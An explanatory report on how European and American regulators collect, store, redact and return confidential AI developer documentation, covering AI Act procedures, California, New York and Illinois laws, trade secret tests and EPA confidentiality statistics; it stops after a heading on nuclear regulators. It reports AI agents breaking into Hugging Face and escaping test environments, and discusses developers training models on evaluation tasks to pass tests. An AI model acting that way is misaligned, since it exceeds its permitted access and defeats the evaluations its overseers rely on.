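# How regulators handle confidential AI developer documentation: storage, access, return and trade secrets

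## What developers hand over, and to whom

Governments in Europe and the United States now collect non-public information about advanced AI models from the companies that build them. Officials use it to check whether a developer tested its model properly, whether the safeguards work and whether the company's public claims are true. The information can also be very valuable to competitors, and parts of it would help someone steal the model or do harm with it. Rules therefore govern what an authority may take, how it must protect the material, who may read it, and when it must publish, return or destroy it. Some of these rules come from new AI statutes, and others come from older law on trade secrets, competition cases and public records.

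*Developer documentation* means anything non-public about a model that its developer gives or shows to a regulator. Some of it will be *trade secrets*, roughly information that has commercial value because its owner keeps it secret. *Confidential business information* is the wider class of commercial information that a regulator has to protect, whether or not it legally qualifies as a trade secret.

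### What one request can bring in

In 2026, two OpenAI models under test generated more than 700 autonomous agents, programs that act without a person approving each step. The agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A regulator might ask for the evaluation logs from a test like this, which checks whether a model can do something dangerous. These logs record the prompts, the model's outputs, the commands it sent to other software, the scores and the settings. An investigator can learn from them how far the model got, which steps worked and which safeguards the testers had switched off.

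Other readers would find the logs useful too. A rival could see what an unreleased model can do and how its developer measures progress. An attacker would get a worked example of an intrusion, possibly through a vulnerability that nobody has fixed yet. Less obviously, the logs could help a developer that wants its next model to pass the tests. Once a company has the tasks and scoring rules, it can train on them, deliberately or because the text ended up in its training data, and a good score then proves very little.

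A request like this usually covers more than the logs, because they are hard to interpret without knowing what the model is and what its developer concluded from the test.

| Material | What it contains | Who could profit from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Design, size, computing power used, test results | A rival, who can copy design choices and skip the failed experiments; a developer wishing to pass, if the test methods are in it |
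| Training data and methods | Data sources and mixture, filtering, training recipe | A rival; an attacker looking for a place to plant corrupted data |
| Evaluation logs | Prompts, outputs, tool calls, scores, settings | A rival, an attacker and a developer wishing to pass the same test |
| Internal risk assessments | The company's own view of dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards | An attacker, who learns where to push; a developer that wants to know how much evidence satisfied the regulator |
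| Incident reports | What failed, how, and who suffered | An attacker who can repeat the method before the repair; a rival courting the same customers |
| Source code | Software for training, running and testing the model | A rival; an attacker hunting for flaws; a developer wishing to pass, if the scoring code is in it |
| Model weights, or access to them | The numbers that training produces and that make the model work | An attacker, who can remove safeguards and run the model unmonitored; a rival, who gets the product without paying for the training |

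Model weights are the most sensitive material a developer can hand over. A rival who gets a leaked memo learns something about the model, but one who gets the weights has the model itself, and the developer cannot patch the stolen copy. Leaked logs and risk assessments cause harm more slowly, but they are much easier to copy by accident because they are ordinary files that people attach to e-mails.

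Regulators also keep some information confidential from the developer, and this two-way confidentiality is unusual for a regulator's file. A company that can watch an official test its model learns what the official is testing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted in July 2026, addresses this in Article 2(3). The Commission may require a developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it.

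### How material reaches the European Commission

The main European statute is the AI Act, which the European Union (2024) adopted as a regulation binding in every member state. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks. Developers have heavier duties for a smaller group of these models, those "with systemic risk", because a failure could have a large effect across the Union.

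Developers produce much of this material because they are required to document their models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's checklist, lists four items that every provider of a general-purpose model should have complete and up to date: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. Providers have longer to comply for models already on the market before 2 August 2025.

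Developers send only some of these documents to the AI Office in Brussels. They publish the training-data summary and give downstream companies the information meant for them. They mostly keep the technical documentation in their own files until the AI Office asks for it, but they have to send incident reports without being asked.

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request information from developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists what a request must contain: its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, a deadline, and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the replies are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then demand access to the model, including its source code and weights.

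The Commission's powers over these developers have applied since 2 August 2026. Before then, much depended on goodwill. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, had said information requests and, where necessary, model access would become mandatory on that date. The 40 staff in the title work on AI safety, which suggests that only a small group inside the Office is likely to read what developers hand over.

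The first requests went out that same month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right for the first batch, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, already described requests sent that week.

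The Commission sent two sets of requests. One, on security, went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models, physically and digitally, against theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies, in particular those that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. A Commission spokesman said the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported for the news service MLex.

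It is less clear than press coverage suggests whether these first requests were binding. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains, for a related group of AI systems, that nobody has to answer a simple request, but a company that does can be fined for misleading the Office; a request by formal decision is stronger. Yet Mondaq also describes requests in general as legally binding, and Euractiv reports that companies must reply, and that one that doesn't will get a second request and risks a fine only after that. The safest reading is that the August letters opened a formal procedure that can later lead to penalties. Fines for violations such as inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

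The companies that had received the August questions replied, and the AI Office began to analyse their answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. ECO reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. ECO's account does not show the Commission asking for raw logs, though the answers are hard to verify without them. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises earlier reporting by Euronews.

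Virkkunen explained the second round by saying that both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Part of the reason was that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. Regulators with the power to demand records can obtain only what a developer has recorded, and here the developer may have had nothing to withhold.

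Regulators also receive material from people other than the developer. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model. The AI Office commits to treating these submissions confidentially. A whistleblower's file is awkward to handle because the developer whose secrets it contains did not choose to send it and could not mark the sensitive passages.

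A developer fighting a fine will hand over still more. Before fining a company, the European Commission must send it *preliminary findings* (a written statement of the suspected breaches) and give it at least 21 days to answer. The Commission's procedural rules limit the answer to 50 pages, but proportionate evidential annexes do not count towards the limit. Logs and source code would naturally go into those annexes, so a company's most sensitive submissions may be ones it makes in its own defence.

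The same rules make digital transmission the norm, with registered mail and hand delivery as exceptions. They also allow for a real-time or near-real-time feed instead of documents, sent through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program query another. The Commission defines the method and duration. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments. Once those are running, the regulator will generate some of the most sensitive evaluation logs itself rather than receive them from developers.

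### How material reaches American authorities

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, and the binding duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

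New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois legislators have proposed a third measure, SB 315.

Under California's law, officials mostly receive developers' conclusions. An official who has a summary of a risk assessment does not hold the logs behind it, so a leak would do less harm, but the summary is harder to check. The number of recipients also matters, because a developer that reports one serious incident to several states and the EU gives an account of it to several authorities, each with its own security and rules on public access.

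At the federal level, developers hand over models voluntarily. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), executive order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs several departments to design a framework within 60 days for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini on WSGR Data Advisor, a developer may ask whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on its advanced cyber capabilities. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days.

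The order makes that access conditional on "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection". Confidentiality limits whom officials may tell, and cybersecurity guards against outsiders breaking in. Insider-risk protection addresses employees or contractors who might misuse legitimate access. Intellectual-property protection matters most when other companies are involved, as the trusted partners are. The order's stated policy also includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries (Federal Register, 2026). The word "appropriate" leaves nearly everything open, including how many people may see a model, on what machines, and what happens to the copy after day 30.

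The framework should contain the answers, but the public cannot read it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents or say who had seen them. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, published on 13 October by the legal publication Lawfare, that it remained unreleased, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does bar such sharing, a developer might face an American condition against sharing a model and a European decision requiring access to the same model.

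The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, and Wilson Sonsini's lawyers treat the arrangement as voluntary, though Conner's headline calls it a de facto licensing system. The lawyers note that the President keeps other powers to demand information from companies, and that the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to obtain information from model makers. A company may reasonably consider that precedent when deciding whether to volunteer its model.

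### Secrecy, safety and accountability

The handling rules have to balance three interests, and officials and companies often run them together under the single word "confidential".

Developers want commercial secrecy to protect what they spent money to learn. Regulators partly share this interest, since companies that expect leaks will write less detailed documents and volunteer less information. The need for secrecy usually fades with time. For example, the training recipe of a model two generations old is worth little to a rival.

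Public safety concerns people who take no part in the exchange. Protecting them often requires secrecy, as with a log that shows a working attack or a file that shows where the weights are stored. But it can equally require quick disclosure, because the owner of a vulnerable system cannot repair a fault they do not know about. Safety concerns also do not expire on a commercial timetable, since instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous long after the model that wrote them has left the market.

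Regulators want a developer's evidence rather than a summary of it because the developer has to answer for its tests and claims. Regulators are also accountable for their own conclusions. A company facing a fine needs to see the case against it, and the public needs some way to judge whether officials asked hard enough questions. European law requires part of this accountability. Before the Commission shows an accused developer confidential material that someone else supplied, it must weigh the need to disclose each document against the harm to the supplier.

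In the Hugging Face example, the three interests call for treating parts of the logs differently. The unreleased model's scores are a commercial matter and could probably be made public after the model's release. The attack steps are a safety matter, so Hugging Face should receive them immediately, but perhaps they should never be made public. For accountability, someone outside both OpenAI and the AI Office should be able to check the official conclusion against the full record. If an authority marks the whole file confidential, it protects the commercial interest but serves safety only by chance and neglects accountability.

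The unpublished American framework is a harder case because the secrets are the government's own. Its criteria for dangerous cyber capabilities may well deserve protection, since a developer could train models towards them and an adversary could learn what worries American defenders. But a rival or an attacker would probably gain little from knowing how long the government keeps a model or which agency is accountable for a leak.

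## What counts as a trade secret, and who decides

"Trade secret" has a legal definition, but companies tend to use the term for anything they would rather not publish. Much of what a developer gives a regulator falls outside the definition or needs protection for some other reason. Trade secret status mainly affects what the regulator may do with a document after receiving it, and doesn't entitle the developer to refuse a regulator's demand.

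### The three-part test

Many national definitions follow TRIPS, the intellectual-property treaty of the WTO, the World Trade Organization. Under Article 39 of the treaty, information qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- People who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily obtain it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- Whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

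Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) uses almost the same words. The directive's preamble says information has commercial value if a leak would probably harm the holder's finances, strategic position or ability to compete. It excludes trivial information and the skills and experience that employees gain in their normal work.

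American federal law is similar. *§1839. Definitions* (2021), in the United States Code, requires reasonable secrecy measures and economic value that comes from other people not knowing the information. Those other people used to be "the public", but in 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act changed this to anyone who could profit from disclosing or using the information. So a training technique that every large AI laboratory already uses is not a trade secret, even if the public has never heard of it. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, splits the American definition into three elements that closely match the treaty's.

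The European directive does not affect laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities, or laws that allow those authorities to publish what they hold. Officials who receive a trade secret must still respect any confidentiality duties they have under other laws.

TRIPS has a special rule for test data that companies submit to governments, but it covers only pharmaceuticals and agricultural chemicals that use new chemical entities. An AI developer's test results fall outside that rule.

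### Other reasons for confidentiality

Confidential business information does not have to pass the three-part test, but the European Commission's procedural rules still protect it as "other confidential information". For example, a developer's contract with a cloud-computing supplier may contain terms that are common in the industry but still confidential between the two companies.

Personal data is information about identifiable people, which can include testers' names in an evaluation log or users' private conversations in a record of real use. The protection exists for those people, so a developer cannot waive it on their behalf.

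Governments classify information on national-security grounds, regardless of how commercially valuable a company considers it. A test of whether a model can explain how to build a nuclear weapon could produce classified records if government experts wrote the questions.

Hazardous information is anything that would help a reader do serious harm, no matter who owns it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, recognises this as a distinct concern by listing trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security as separate grounds for redacting a document.

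A single log can contain all of these. It makes sense to let the developer decide whether to object if the only harm from a leak would be that the developer loses money, but a regulator shouldn't release information that would put other people in danger just because the developer didn't object.

### Six items put to the test

**A training-data mixture**, the list of data sources and the share of training each one receives, usually qualifies as a trade secret. Many of the sources may be public, but the mixture can still qualify because the test applies to the "precise configuration and assembly" of the parts. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, likewise explains in its guide to trade secrets that a combination of publicly known elements can qualify. The European duty to publish a training-data summary narrows the claim slightly. Once a developer has named a source in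 its summary, the name is no longer secret, but the proportions can be.

**A reinforcement-learning recipe** is the easiest case. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it towards attempts that score well. The recipe covers the choice of tasks, the scoring and the settings, which a developer finds through expensive trial and error. *Trade Secrets In The AI Era*, a law-firm article (Maienza, 2025), lists reinforcement-learning strategies among the AI assets best suited to trade secret protection. This protection does not stop a rival from discovering the same recipe independently, and a researcher who changes jobs may take general skills but not the settings.

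A rough figure for a released model's **total training compute**, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, often doesn't qualify as a trade secret, because outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. SB 53 also applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer that publishes a report on a model under that law effectively discloses that the model exceeds that threshold. An exact figure for an unreleased model is more likely to qualify, because a rival could compare it with the model's performance and learn how efficient the training was.

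**A failed safety evaluation** is the hardest of the six. Parts of it can be trade secrets, such as the test method or the discovery that a certain training technique does not make a model safer, which a rival could use to avoid the same mistake. The fact that the model failed is a more doubtful case. It might qualify under the directive's broad idea of commercial value, since bad news can drive away customers, but that reading would let a company claim protection for its own failings. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model, and this reading would undermine that requirement by letting them redact embarrassing results.

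Under European law, courts must reject a trade secret claim against someone who, to protect the public interest, revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity. Failing a test is not misconduct in itself, and a developer that finds a problem and fixes it has done what it should. But releasing the model without fixing it and telling customers that it passed could be misconduct.

**A working jailbreak**, a prompt or technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, needs protection mainly for safety reasons. If a user finds one by experimenting with a public chatbot, the developer will struggle to claim it as a trade secret, because the directive treats testing a publicly available product as a lawful way to learn about it, and American law does not count reverse engineering as improper. The developer's terms of use might forbid such testing, and the directive allows valid contractual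 limits, but the terms would not bind someone who never accepted them.

A developer that finds the jailbreak in its own laboratory has a stronger claim to trade secret protection. Trade secret law would still suit the problem poorly, because the owner of a secret may disclose it at any time and has no duty to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. SB 53's cybersecurity and public-safety grounds fit better. They also suggest that protection should end once the weakness is fixed and the technique no longer works on other models.

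**A dataset licensed from a third party** can easily pass the test, but the secret may not be the developer's to disclose. A publisher or data company may have spent years building the collection and may license it only under a confidentiality agreement. The developer can also have legal rights in the secret. The United States Code counts someone who holds a licence to a trade secret as an owner, and the European Union's directive uses the term "trade secret holder" for anyone who lawfully controls the information. These rights let the developer defend the secret against theft, but they don't settle whether it may show the dataset to a regulator without telling the supplier.

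### How the Commission decides a claim

In Europe, the company makes the claim and the Commission decides whether to accept it. The procedure is in Article 9 of the European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026. The starting point is that the Commission does not disclose business secrets or other confidential information from a case file unless the AI Act or the rules on access to the file provide otherwise. It then works like this:

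1. The Commission tells the "originators" of documents that the company under investigation may receive access to them. Anyone who supplied a document voluntarily agrees to that possibility by doing so.
2. The Commission may require originators to mark the documents, statements or passages they consider confidential, and to name the person or company whose secret each one is.
3. The Commission may set a deadline for three further things: a justification of the claim for each document or part of a document, a non-confidential version with clear redactions, and a concise description of each piece of information removed.
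4. If the company does not comply, the Commission may conclude that the information is not confidential.
5. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it tells the company that it intends to disclose and allows one week for objections. If the company objects, the Commission may adopt a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date, at least one week after it notifies the company.

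Suppose a developer submits a 60-page evaluation report. If the Commission asked for justifications, marking the cover "confidential" would not be enough. The developer might replace one paragraph with the description "settings used in the final stage of training", explain to the Commission how a rival could use those settings, and leave the rest of the page readable. If the Commission still disagreed and the developer objected on the last permitted day, the developer would have at least about two weeks between the first notice and disclosure, which is not long to ask a court to intervene.

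This procedure will be harder to apply to logs. A company can describe every redaction in a 60-page report, but a log from hundreds of agents may contain many thousands of sensitive entries. Article 9 does not specify how finely a company must divide such a file. The Commission will probably have to accept descriptions of whole groups of entries, which makes it easier for harmless entries to be withheld along with the secret ones.

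The procedure also covers only documents that the Commission obtains for proceedings it has formally opened with a view to a possible fine. It does not clearly cover answers to earlier information requests. However, the Commission can require markings on documents in its file, which presumably includes earlier answers once it opens a case. Developers would be sensible to mark their secrets from the beginning, because a redaction is easier to justify while the engineers who wrote the document still remember why the information mattered. Maienza recommends keeping a file of reasons for every confidentiality claim.

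The rule on silence works well for commercial secrets but not for hazardous information. If a company doesn't answer a letter about its own secret, the Commission can reasonably assume that disclosure will do little damage. But a developer that has repaired its own system may see no commercial value in an old attack log and not mark it as confidential. Other companies may still run the same vulnerable software, and the people at risk don't know that the log exists. Because Article 9 uses the word "may" here, officials can still protect the log, but they have to notice the danger themselves.

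The Commission's power to overrule a company also needs limits, because a mistaken disclosure cannot be undone. Article 9 gives the company a chance to respond and, if it objects, a written decision. It gives much less guidance on what counts as an "overriding interest". In some cases the Commission can avoid choosing between disclosure and confidentiality by showing unredacted files only to a company's outside lawyers and experts.

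### California lets developers redact first

SB 53 lets the developer decide first what to withhold. When publishing a required document, such as its safety framework or the report that accompanies a new model, the developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect one of the four interests listed earlier or to comply with state or federal law. In the published version, it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as it can without defeating its purpose. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

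Under the European rule, the Commission already has the full document and decides what others may see, whereas under the California rule, the developer decides what to publish and may never have shown the original to an official. California law does not require an official to approve redactions before publication, nor does it set a one-week timetable for disputes. A reader who sees "removed to protect cybersecurity" has no direct way to check whether that is true.

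A large developer that redacts too much risks a lawsuit. The state's Attorney General can sue if it fails to publish a compliant document, and the penalty can reach $1 million per violation. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty section does not apply to smaller frontier developers, but they also have less to redact, because their reports mostly cover basic facts such as release dates, supported languages and intended uses.

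California's approach has the practical advantage that the public can read a redacted document on the day a model comes out, without waiting for officials to review it line by line. Because developers must keep the original, someone could also check the redactions later. But this does little good if nobody checks, and SB 53 does not require anyone to sample the redactions regularly.

### Secrets that belong to someone else

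Licensed datasets expose a gap in both systems, and so do reports by outside testers, who may have confidential methods of their own.

SB 53 mentions only "the frontier developer's trade secrets". Martinez, writing for the American University Business Law Review, notes that a developer may still be able to redact a supplier's secret by arguing that trade secret law or contract law requires it. How much it may remove on that basis is uncertain, and it risks breaching its agreement with the supplier by removing too little or SB 53 by removing too much.

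The right to redact also covers only published documents. Martinez concludes that developers presumably cannot redact the risk summaries they send to California's Office of Emergency Services. Confidentiality agreements usually make an exception for disclosures that the law requires, but some disclosures under SB 53 are optional. For example, the law encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving less powerful models, so the usual exception may not protect a developer that reports one. Federal law gives some immunity to people who reveal trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so a routine filing would not obviously qualify.

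Martinez proposes rewriting the contracts to name the disclosures that SB 53 requires or permits, and perhaps to require the developer to warn its supplier before making one. That seems right for new agreements, but it will not help much with older licences unless both sides agree to reopen them.

The European procedure is better designed for this, because the Commission can require a developer to identify whose secret each passage contains. A supplier may still never hear about the request. The Commission must notify a document's originator, but it is unclear whether that is the supplier that compiled a dataset or the developer that submitted it. If it is the developer, the supplier depends on the developer to mark the supplier's secret, justify the claim and meet the deadline. A developer could even agree to possible access on everyone's behalf by submitting the material voluntarily.

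Under the directive, disclosing a trade secret is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. This protects the developer from a trade secret claim, but the supplier still loses control of its information.

### Do companies claim too much?

There is a good case for letting developers decide which of their information is a trade secret. They know what they spent to learn something and whether their rivals already know it. An official may not realise that a harmless-looking number, combined with a published benchmark score, reveals how a model was trained. Wrongly releasing a document is also harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, because an authority can release a withheld document later but can't make a disclosed one secret again. Maienza adds that companies face uncertainty when regulators have discretion over whether a redaction is "reasonably justified",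 as they do under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

However, the same developer gains from claiming too much. Marking an extra page takes almost no effort, while a lawyer who leaves a valuable page unmarked may have to explain it to the client. Some redactions will also spare the company embarrassment. Most of the harm falls on other people, who have to judge the company's safety with less information.

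Chemicals regulation offers decades of evidence on confidentiality claims. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects information about chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and companies may claim parts of it as confidential. In 2005 GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of companies' notices about new chemicals contained some information claimed as confidential. The EPA generally treated a claim as valid unless someone challenged it, and it challenged only about 14 a year. Companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged.

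The EPA picked claims it thought were both important and probably inappropriate, mostly about health and safety studies, so a high withdrawal rate was to be expected and does not mean that nearly all claims were false. The 95% figure also doesn't show how much information companies claimed as confidential, because it counts a notice even if the company claimed a single line. GAO noted that the EPA had no data on how many claims were inappropriate, though an EPA study from 1992 had found extensive problems. Denison's *Worse than we thought*, written for an environmental campaign group, describes a 1992 report commissioned by the EPA as documenting a "rampant rise in illegitimate" claims.

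Better numbers exist for the period after 2016, when Congress changed the law. The EPA now has to review claims about a chemical's identity once the chemical is on the market, plus at least a quarter of most other claims, and it has 90 days to do so. According to the EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, it had made final decisions in 10,693 of the cases received by April 2025:

| Decision | Cases | Share |
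|---|---|---|
| All reviewed claims approved | 6,483 | 61% |
| All reviewed claims denied | 3,042 | 28% |
| Some approved, some denied | 1,168 | 11% |

In about 39% of decided cases, the EPA rejected at least part of the company's claim. This is strong evidence against simply trusting the submitter. It is weaker evidence of dishonesty, because the totals do not separate false claims from real secrets that a company failed to document properly.

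The rate has also varied widely. Figures published by the National Law Review show that by June 2019 the EPA had approved every claim in 523 cases and denied every claim in only 5. By January 2021 it had denied every claim in 602 of 1,581 decided cases, or 38%. Companies' honesty can hardly have changed that fast, so the mix of cases and the way officials reviewed them probably explain much of the change. The 39% is therefore not a sound forecast for AI.

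Most of the companies' claims survive review, so a regulator that ignored their markings would expose many real secrets. Article 9 sensibly has the company explain what is secret and why, and leaves the decision to an official who gains nothing from secrecy.

That only works if officials have time to decide. In 2005 the EPA told GAO that it lacked the resources to investigate claims widely, and even under the newer law it reports 17,364 cases still under review. That figure needs some caution, because the EPA's categories add up to more than its stated total. The AI Office is small and its files will be technical. If it tried to examine every redaction in every log, it would probably fall behind too, and the claims it hadn't examined would stand by default.

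Checking a sample would be more realistic. Officials could examine all claims about failed safety tests, where companies have the strongest motive to hide something, and a random selection of the rest. California could do the same with the originals that developers must keep. A company that doesn't know which redactions an official will check has a reason to justify all of them properly.

Claims should also expire. Chemical companies told GAO that they did not object in principle to renewing their claims after a long period, such as five years or more. A shorter period would suit AI developers' commercial secrets, which become outdated quickly, as long as officials check for hazardous material before treating an expired claim as permission to publish.

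## Taking a copy or inspecting in place

A developer can show a regulator its evaluation logs in two basic ways. It can send the files, which gives the regulator its own copy (*custody*), or it can let officials examine them on systems or premises that the developer controls, without taking a copy (*inspection in place*). With inspection in place, the regulator doesn't have to secure, redact or eventually delete the files, but it can look at them again only if the developer still has them and lets officials back in.

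Several arrangements fall between the two:

| Arrangement | What officials can do | Who ends up holding what |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | Read, search, copy and analyse the files on their own machines | Regulator and developer both hold the files |
| Secure computing environment | Run their own searches and programs on the files inside a locked system, and take out only results that have passed a check | Whoever runs the system holds the files; the regulator keeps the results |
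| View-only data room | Read documents on a screen from their own office, while the software blocks downloading and printing | The developer, or a host it hires, holds the files |
| Reading room | Read documents on the developer's premises, perhaps taking notes | The developer holds the files; the regulator keeps any notes |
| Access through an interface | Send prompts to the model and record its outputs | The developer holds the model; the regulator keeps the outputs |

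Officials who test a model through an interface never hold a copy of it, but their tests create evaluation logs that somebody has to protect.

### How much a regulator may ask for

Under Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticizes the Act for not defining "strictly necessary", but treats the phrase as a limit on disclosure and finds it too demanding for regulators. A limit on requests applies earlier, because it helps determine whether a file leaves the developer at all.

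The closest court guidance comes from competition law. In 2020 the European Commission demanded internal documents from Meta Platforms Ireland, part of the Facebook group. Meta asked the EU's General Court to annul the demand, arguing that it would cover many irrelevant files. The court dismissed the case in 2023. According to Alessi's slide presentation on the judgment, *T-451/20* (2026), the Commission only needed to reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that the information might help it decide whether Meta had broken the rules. It did not have to justify every search term separately. Meta appealed. In February 2026 an Advocate General, who gives the Court of Justice non-binding advice, proposed upholding the ruling (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026).

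That standard is easy to meet. The AI Act adds the word "strictly", so judges may expect more of the AI Office, though it's not yet clear how much more. A developer could also argue that the rule covers the form of a request as well as its subject, so officials who can do the job by looking at a log don't strictly need a copy. This argument stretches the rule, whose wording concerns which data an authority asks for. But EU authorities must also act proportionately, and a developer that offers a workable way to inspect the log in place can fairly ask why the Office needs more.

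The Act's preamble doesn't settle the point. Under the European Commission's *Recital 167*, authorities should work in a way that protects both trade secrets and the effective implementation of the Act.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the EU's AI Office, can ask the Office to obtain a developer's documents. Under rules from the European Commission (2025), the Office must then assess whether a request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It would make sense for the Office to assess its own requests the same way, and to record why inspecting each item in place would not be enough.

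### What European law allows

The AI Office can take custody of documents, because a request under Article 91 can cover all the documentation the Act requires these developers to create, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*.

For the models themselves, Article 2 of the European Commission's procedural rules gives a list of the kinds of access that a decision may demand:

- an API, through which officials send prompts and receive answers much as a paying customer does
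- "internal access", which the rules leave undefined but which presumably means versions and tools that only the developer's staff can use
- the source code
- the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction, for example by reading the model's internal calculations partway through an answer and changing them to see what happens.

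The access can be as extensive as that of the developer's own employees. This matters because a customer's interface often includes filters that block dangerous requests. An official who tests the model through that interface learns whether the filters work, but not what the model could do without them.

The Commission must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline in its decision, and it may set minimum technical requirements. A developer could nominally comply by answering one prompt a minute, but a test of 50,000 prompts would then take about five weeks. The rules forbid technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The access the Commission demands must also be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose, so a question about how a chatbot answers the public would hardly justify a demand for the weights. *European Commission Proposes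 Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), by the law firm CMS, drew attention to the breadth of these powers when the Commission published its draft.

The rules leave open whether "access to model weights" means a copy in Brussels or the use of weights that stay on the developer's machines. The Commission could specify either. Using the weights in place is the better default, because weights are the most damaging thing to leak and officials can run most tests on the developer's hardware.

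The Commission may also be unable to take custody of some files because, under Article 14, it treats a digital document as not received if it contains viruses, malware or other threats. Evaluation logs from a hacking test may well contain working attack code written by the model. The Commission has to tell the sender and allow time to fix the problem, but removing the attack code also removes some of the most important evidence. Unless the Commission sets up a special channel for such files, examining them in an isolated environment may be the only way to see them in full.

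### What Illinois law allows

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 7 July 2026, making it the first American law to require annual outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result.

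Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may limit note-taking, forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove anything, and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. It may impose these restrictions to protect confidential business information and the same four interests that justify redactions in California.

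The state gets less information than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer keeps the unredacted version, and if those officials ask for access to the report, they also get it "with redactions".

An Attorney General who suspects that an audit missed something may have little to work with, because the developer holds the evidence, the auditor may have no notes, and the state has a report from which the developer has removed passages. The report must describe the audit's method and the nature of the information reviewed, so officials at least know where to look. The Act also exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if they reach the state, so legislators evidently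 expected the state to receive some of them. But the audit provisions don't give officials a clear right to demand them.

### How nuclear regulators divide viewing from copying

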